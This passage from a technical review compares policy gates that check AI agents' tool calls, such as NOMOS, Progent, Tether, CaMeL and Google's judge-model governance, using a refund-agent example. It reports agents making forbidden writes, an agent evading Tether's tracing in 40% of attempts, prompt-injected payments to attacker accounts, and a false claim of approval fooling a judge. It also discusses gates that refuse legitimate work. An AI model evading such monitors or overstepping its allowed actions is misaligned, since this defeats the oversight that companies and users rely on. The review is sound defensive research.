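Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with new random seeds, and the gain was almost the same (30.8% to 43.1%). The chance of five successes in a row rose from 8% to 26%. In 78% of the failures they studied, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. When the gate blocks a wrong change, the agent gets a chance to act correctly instead.

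Most of the benefit came from one gate, which checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct. A gate for baggage charges was right in only 2 of 42 refusals. The team wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so a company shouldn't expect an equal gain from a first draft. These results also come from an old model, GPT-4o mini. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team didn't repeat that test. The gates also fail open, so if one crashes, the call goes through.

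In Im's gates, a model, GPT-4.1 mini, makes the decision, so they are not policy gates. The model also lacked important information, because it worked from a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each message, while the shop's tool results averaged 976. In one run, the model repeatedly rejected a proper order change because the digest had cut off the order's status. In another, the digest left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity.

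Im's study was also likely to miss a modest benefit from the gates. Only the strictest of the three gate settings could block a write, and the main comparison was between that setting and no gates. Without gates, there were only 58 forbidden writes in 300 airline runs and 2 in 240 retail runs, so the gates had few to prevent. Im also split the data by domain and model and corrected for eight tests, which made a small effect harder to detect. For the airline agent with GPT-4.1 mini, the gates removed 11 forbidden writes and 4 new ones appeared. This is encouraging but could be chance. Im's result is therefore a warning about badly informed gates, but only weak evidence against deterministic ones.

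The other tests fit a simpler explanation, in which the benefit depends on the tools. The table shows the change in task success, in percentage points, with FORGE's results included for comparison:

| Gate | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | +12.4 | −4.7 (eight tasks) |
| NOMOS | +8.4 | −2.2 |
| FORGE | +6.8 | +1.1 |
| LEANGUARD with feedback | +2.4 | −7.9 |

The models and test conditions differ, and several of these changes in results could be due to chance. But every gate did better in the airline tasks, where the tools accept forbidden requests, than in retail. The retail tools already refuse many such requests, so a gate adds less protection and can still block legitimate ones. A company can check whether its own tools refuse forbidden requests by sending them a few.

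Im has released the code, prompts, recordings and human labels. Reddy and colleagues promised to release their code on publication.

### Compiling the refund manual

All of these systems can enforce rule A once someone decides whether the limit applies per refund or per order. With NOMOS, a person must first write the condition that compares the amount with 200.

Rule B needs a total across all conversations. A ToolGuard guard could get it from a read-only tool, but two simultaneous refunds could both pass, as in AgentSpec. NOMOS would need a new condition and a tool result that contains the total. LEANGUARD is the best fit because it records each refund before the payment runs and keeps counting it if the outcome is unknown. Its rules can also look back over a set period, so "a day" can mean exactly 24 hours. The company must ensure that the record includes all the agent's conversations.

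None of the four systems tracks where a piece of text came from, so none can enforce the precise version of rule C. NOMOS can require that the user named an email's recipient, but like Dogwood's rule about addresses, this doesn't check the email's contents. ToolGuard's first stage should set aside the sentence about customer records because a guard can't check it. But the model might instead write a guard that searches for phone numbers, and a reviewer might assume that it covers the whole sentence.

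## How the designs compare

The nine cases put the gate at different points between the model and the tool call's effect, from the agent's own program to the Linux kernel. In the table below, "memory" means what a rule can use besides the current request. The trust column lists the parts that can defeat a rule if they fail or an attacker controls them.

| Case | Position of the gate | Intent it reads | Rule language | Memory | Author of the rules | What must be trusted | Licence and maturity |
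|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent and AgentSpec | Agent program; Progent also has a proxy | Tool name and arguments | Conditions on arguments; triggers with Python checks | Progent: none. AgentSpec: the current run | Progent: people, or a model for each task. AgentSpec: developers | The agent program and, in Progent, any model that writes rules | Public research code |
| Codex and Gemini CLI | Agent harness | Words of a shell command; in Gemini CLI also other tools' arguments | Word or text patterns | None | Users and administrators | The harness, the rule files and Codex's sandbox | Apache 2.0; Codex's rules are experimental |
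| Microsoft's toolkit | Proxy in front of MCP servers | Tool name and arguments | YAML, Rego or Cedar | Call counts; in version 5.0, whatever the host supplies | Company | The proxy, the network rules and the host's data | MIT; public preview |
| Faramesh | Local program between agent and tools | Tool call; in the paper, a standard record | FPL | Spending totals | Company | The gate, its key store and the operating system | Mozilla Public License 2.0; young project |
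| Cedar and Dogwood | Gateway in front of tools | Tool call; in Dogwood also earlier calls and results | Cedar, with temporal conditions in Dogwood | Cedar: none. Dogwood: one session's events | Company | The gateway, the event log and the session identifiers | Open source; Dogwood's interpreter is not for production |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Interpreter or agent loop | Planned program or tool call, with labelled data | Rules about labels | Labels on the run's data | Developers | The labels, the tracking code and the user's request | CaMeL: unmaintained research code. FIDES: experimental in Microsoft's framework |
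| OpenShell and Strands Box | Sandbox around the agent or its scripts | File, process and network operations | YAML, moving to Cedar; Dogwood | OpenShell: none. Strands Box: earlier events | Company | The kernel, container and proxy, or a script interpreter | OpenShell: Apache 2.0, early CNCF project. Strands Box: new in October 2026 |
| ActPlane and Tether | Linux kernel; disposable file layer | System calls | Each has its own | Labels; in ActPlane also earlier events | ActPlane: company and agent. Tether: company | The kernel, the tracing code and the first labels | ActPlane: MIT, research code. Tether: no public code |
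| ToolGuard and NOMOS | Just before the tool runs | Tool call, with the conversation or facts from it | Generated Python; a fixed list of conditions | The current conversation | A model, from the company's manual | The model's reading of the manual | ToolGuard: public code. NOMOS: no public code |

### Why the table has no test results

Comparing attack rates across the nine cases would be misleading because no benchmark covers them all. Im notes that each enforcement system comes with its own benchmark. Researchers have run Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and NOMOS on AgentDojo, but Tether's team replayed recorded programming work, and Fatmi tested the Faramesh design without an agent.

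Most direct comparisons come from people proposing a rival system. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Cedar, OpenShell, Dogwood and Strands Box on four features, and only Tether has all four. The features include tracking data through any number of steps and proving properties of whole runs, which are Tether's strengths. Adding a feature for comparing amounts of money would favor Cedar, since Tether can't enforce a refund limit. The researchers couldn't run Strands Box on their benchmarks because its restricted shell doesn't run ordinary Linux programs. The comparison therefore lists features and doesn't test how well each system works.

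Yu and colleagues ran Progent's code to compare it with NOMOS, but they tested only the weaker of Progent's two forms, in which a model writes the policies. Progent's team reports that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against policies written by hand, but Yu and colleagues couldn't test those because the public repository doesn't include them.

### The three refund rules

The next table shows which designs can enforce the refund agent's rules, and what each needs in order to do so:

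| Case | Rule A: at most 200 dollars per refund | Rule B: at most 500 dollars in 24 hours | Rule C: customer records stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent and AgentSpec | Yes | With custom code and a shared record of payments | Text matching only, which misses paraphrases |
| Codex and Gemini CLI | For direct commands, with a list or text pattern | Only with a separate hook that keeps the total | No, though Codex can cut off the network |
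| Microsoft's toolkit | Yes | In version 5.0, if the host keeps the total | In version 5.0, if the host labels the data |
| Faramesh | Yes | Yes, if the budget covers a rolling 24 hours | Only if a person reads every outside email |
| Cedar and Dogwood | Yes | In Dogwood, within one session | Crude version, or a check on the address |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Needs a separate check on the amount | No | Yes, if the labels are right, but many tasks fail |
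| OpenShell and Strands Box | Only by blocking routes to the payment provider | Only if Strands Box records the amounts | Blocks uploads to unlisted addresses, but can't check an email's text |
| ActPlane and Tether | No | No | Covers files and scripts; crude for email |
| ToolGuard and NOMOS | Yes, once someone settles what the manual means | If another program supplies the total | No |

Rule A is easy to enforce wherever the gate receives the amount as a number. Microsoft's version 5.0 is the only design in which a written policy could cover all three rules, but the company using it would have to build the running total and the data tracking itself.

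### Business meaning or wider coverage

A gate that reads tool calls receives the amount of a refund but can miss a payment made by a script. A gate in the operating system covers the script but may not receive the amount.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how much of an agent's activity a gate checks from each position. They listed 15 routes an agent can act through and eight arrangements of gates, including one with no gate. For each arrangement, they replayed 15 fixed actions through a real agent harness, without a model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They compared the sensor's record with the gate's log to tell whether the gate had checked an action, the action had bypassed the gate, or something else had blocked it.

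Gateways had detailed information about each call but covered few routes. A gate in the kernel could in principle cover nearly all of them, but it would receive file paths and network addresses, not the tool's name. Adding Microsoft's gateway to the harness's own checks gave the rules more information but covered no new routes. Network rules that blocked all other connections did help, and the kernel sensor confirmed that direct connections failed.

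ActPlane checked fewer than half of the actions, though its position in the kernel would allow it to check many more, because a kernel gate covers only the operations that its developers have attached it to. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that the team tried.

Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 routes and inferred the results for the rest. They also measured whether a gate checked an action, but not whether its decision was right. They weren't promoting a gate of their own, though, so their comparison is more neutral than most.

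For the refund agent, detail about what each call means matters more than wide coverage. The agent has three tools and no shell, so a gateway can cover everything it does if the network rules close the other routes. For a programming agent, wide coverage is worth the loss of detail because the agent can do almost anything through a script.

### Memory makes rules harder to check

Zheng and colleagues give some idea of how often rules need memory. They examined 1,361 instructions to coding agents from 64 popular projects, using a model to classify them and people to check a sample of 100:

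| What a gate would need to check the instruction | Share |
|---|---|
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| A single event, such as a push to the main branch | 29% |
| The order of events, or where data came from | 16% |
| A judgment about the agent's reasoning or writing style | 17% |

Rules that need memory are a minority, but 81% of the projects had at least one. These rules are also the vaguest, and about 95% of them left out something the gate would need, such as the name of the test command. Someone therefore has to fill in the missing details as well as build the memory.

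Some rules must combine several facts about the past. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an email that is harmless if its text depends only on a public document, but dangerous if its text depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. FORGE can block the dangerous email and allow the harmless one, but a gate that checks only the email itself can't distinguish them.

The cost is that a rule with memory is harder to analyze. Cedar's tools have to consider only every possible request. With memory, the verdict also depends on what happened earlier, so a program has to consider every possible sequence of actions:

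for all a₁, …, aₙ: the state after a₁, …, aₙ is safe

Tether uses mathematical induction because a sequence of actions can have any length, so checking every sequence one at a time would never finish. If the starting state is safe, and every permitted action leads from a safe state to another safe state, then no sequence of permitted actions can reach an unsafe state. Such a proof takes more work than an automatic comparison of two Cedar policies.

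Memory also adds components that the company must trust, such as Dogwood's event log and Tether's tracing code. An early version of the tracing code had gaps, and an agent trying to evade Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts. After two rounds of fixes, the agent no longer succeeded, but the test had only ten tasks, so other gaps may remain.

### Rules that change during a task

A fixed policy can't anticipate everything a user will ask for. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 9.4% of the instructions that software could check depended on the current task, such as those that applied "unless explicitly requested". Progent handles such cases by writing a policy for each task and changing it as the agent works.

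However, this flexibility didn't help in Yu and colleagues' banking test. Without an attack, NOMOS, whose rules stay the same for every task, completed 70.8% of the tasks, 8.3 percentage points more than Progent. With so few tasks, that difference could be chance. Under attack, NOMOS completed 67.4%, and its lead of 15.3 points was statistically significant. Progent's model sometimes wrote a policy too narrow to permit the task.

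NOMOS was safer partly because it refused some legitimate work. One user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. NOMOS's policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it refused both the attacker's account and the real one. Progent allowed payment to the attacker's account. Neither gate can determine which account number in an untrusted file is genuine.

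Progent also requires trust in the model that writes the first policy and in whoever approves later expansions of it. ActPlane avoids most of this need for trust because its agent can only make the rules stricter, but an agent that legitimately needs more access has to wait for a person to grant it.

### Default deny turns harm into refusals

If a company adds a store-credit tool and forgets to write a rule for it, AgentSpec lets the agent use the tool, so the agent can give away money, while Progent blocks the tool, so the agent can't do its job. The blocked tool usually costs the company less, and someone will notice it sooner.

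But refusals also cause problems. Progent blocked many harmless runs in the VIGIL team's test. Writing a complete list of permitted actions takes a lot of work. Sistla and colleagues note that security specialists took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an older access-control system for Linux. Users who face constant refusals may also loosen the rules, as Codex users did when they permanently allowed every `python` command.

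A refused tool call does less harm if the agent can finish the task another way, and the gates that Reddy and colleagues tested even raised task success. Default deny therefore suits the refund agent, which has a few tools with clear limits, better than a programming agent that needs a new command every few minutes.

### Four tests for structured intent

How far a gate can rely on its description of an action depends partly on whether the model or ordinary code produces it. The model writes tool calls, shell commands and CaMeL's plans, as well as the reasons in Sato's proposed declarations. Ordinary code produces Fatmi's standard record, FIDES's labels and Tether's list of effects. A description written by the model can still be safe to use. If the model writes 150 in a call to `issue_refund` and the tool pays exactly that amount, the gate can rely on the figure without relying on the model's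 honesty.

The description therefore has to match what runs. Microsoft's proxy forwards the same call it checked, and CaMeL's interpreter runs the program the planner wrote. When the gate and the tool are further apart, a signed permit can link them, as in Arbiter. A shell command matches what runs but may not show a script's effects. Tether's list comes from the execution, so it is accurate as long as the tracing is complete. The agent's reasons cannot be matched to what runs, because nothing in the execution shows why the model asked for the refund.

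Tool calls preserve business meaning best because they have separate fields for the amount and the customer. Much of that meaning is lost below the level of tool calls. Fatmi's record keeps the amount and the customer, and adds an estimate of how far the effects could spread. Labels add the source of the data, which neither a tool call nor a list of effects includes on its own.

The formats that keep the least business meaning are the easiest to reuse. One Tether rule can cover file copies made by different programs, while a rule about a tool call depends on the names the tool's developer chose. Fatmi's record can be reused across tools only if someone maintains its table of names.

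For the refund agent, an ordinary tool call is the best choice. It does well on everything except reuse, and a company with one refund tool has little need for that.

### What companies have deployed

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Wang and colleagues compared research with practice. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. The table shows how many papers proposed each kind of protection and how many products had it, along with relevant releases since then:

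| Protection | Papers | Products, of 21 | Shipped since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, networks and other resources | 4 | 16 | OpenShell's stable 0.1 series |
| Approval of individual actions by a person | 5 | 15 | |
| Written rules | 13 | 14 | Dogwood rules in AWS's gateway |
| Labels on data or tools | 8 | 0 | FIDES in Microsoft's framework, as an experimental feature |
| Automatic comparison with the user's intent | 5 | 0 | Google's semantic governance policies, in preview |

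Both zeros are therefore out of date. The second may have been too low even in April, because Claude Code's Auto Mode, which Anthropic had described in March, uses a reviewing model that receives the user's messages. Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto Mode, now the default in Claude Code, comes close to doing that for many actions.

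"Written rules" includes much more than policy gates. By the survey's count, 5 of the 14 production policy layers depend on the agent's own model to follow instructions in a text file. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary users write their rules in plain language, which products usually rely on the model to obey, while the reliable engines require a settings file or a programming language. The people who most need dependable rules are often the least able to write them in these formats, and ordinary users were not expected to write the rules in any of the 13 papers on written rules.

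The popularity of approvals and resource limits is weaker evidence that people must remain involved than Wang and colleagues suggest. Companies may choose approval prompts because they are easy to build, and the survey describes users approving requests without reading them. The survey also relies on public documentation, so it may have missed protections that companies don't advertise. Its counts are useful for finding out what companies sell, but they don't measure how well those protections work.

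### Google's opposite choice

Google's semantic governance policies let a language model decide whether each tool call may run. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that the feature was in preview (*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

Google Cloud says a company writes its rules in plain English. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, Google's gateway intercepts the response and sends it to a second model, the judge. The judge also receives the user's request, the conversation, the tool descriptions and the company's rules. It checks whether the call follows the rules and whether it matches the user's request. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a refusal and an explanation. In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the judge rejects a refund for an $89 order.

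This design has several advantages. The judge reads the rule as written, so no compiler can reverse its meaning, as NOMOS's did with the telecom policy. A compliance officer can write or change a rule without a programmer. The judge can also consider the content of a message, which fixed rules do poorly. In another of Google's examples, which resembles rule C, unreleased financial results may go only to company addresses, so the judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. For the refund agent, a judge could allow "your refund is on its way" and block a paraphrase of a private note, without labels on every field.

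The drawback is that the judge's verdicts may vary. Google warns of this and recommends a trial period in which the judge doesn't block anything. The judge also doesn't check responses that the model streams (sends piece by piece). It receives only the first part of any tool description that exceeds a set length, so a condition at the end of a long description may have no effect.

A false statement can also lead the judge to allow a call. Google Cloud's guidance on writing rules describes a marketing agent that needs a manager's approval to start a campaign. The judge allows the campaign after the user writes that a named vice president has approved it. This may be acceptable when the user is a trusted employee, but a customer who talks directly to the refund agent could just as easily claim that a supervisor approved the refund. The check on intent wouldn't catch this, because the customer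 does want the refund.

Google's examples show how the judge should behave but don't measure how often it does so. Tests of other judges gave mixed results. In Tether's comparison, Auto Mode missed about one in twelve attack runs. In Im's study, people confirmed 11 cases in which a customer-service agent had made a forbidden change. The main judge approved at least 10 of them, even when it had the written policy. A stronger model approved 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations. The judges in Im's study reviewed finished conversations, so a judge that checks one call at a time might do better.

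A judge is also slow. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each database change, and the average run took 74% longer. Their own gate takes microseconds to make a decision.

Google intends the judge to work alongside separate access rules. According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, these rules block every connection that a company hasn't explicitly allowed, and the judge can't override them. A company could use the judge in the same way for the refund agent, with a deterministic gate for rules A and B and a judge that can only add refusals. The judge might still block a harmless email or miss a leak by mistake, but it couldn't approve a 250-dollar refund.
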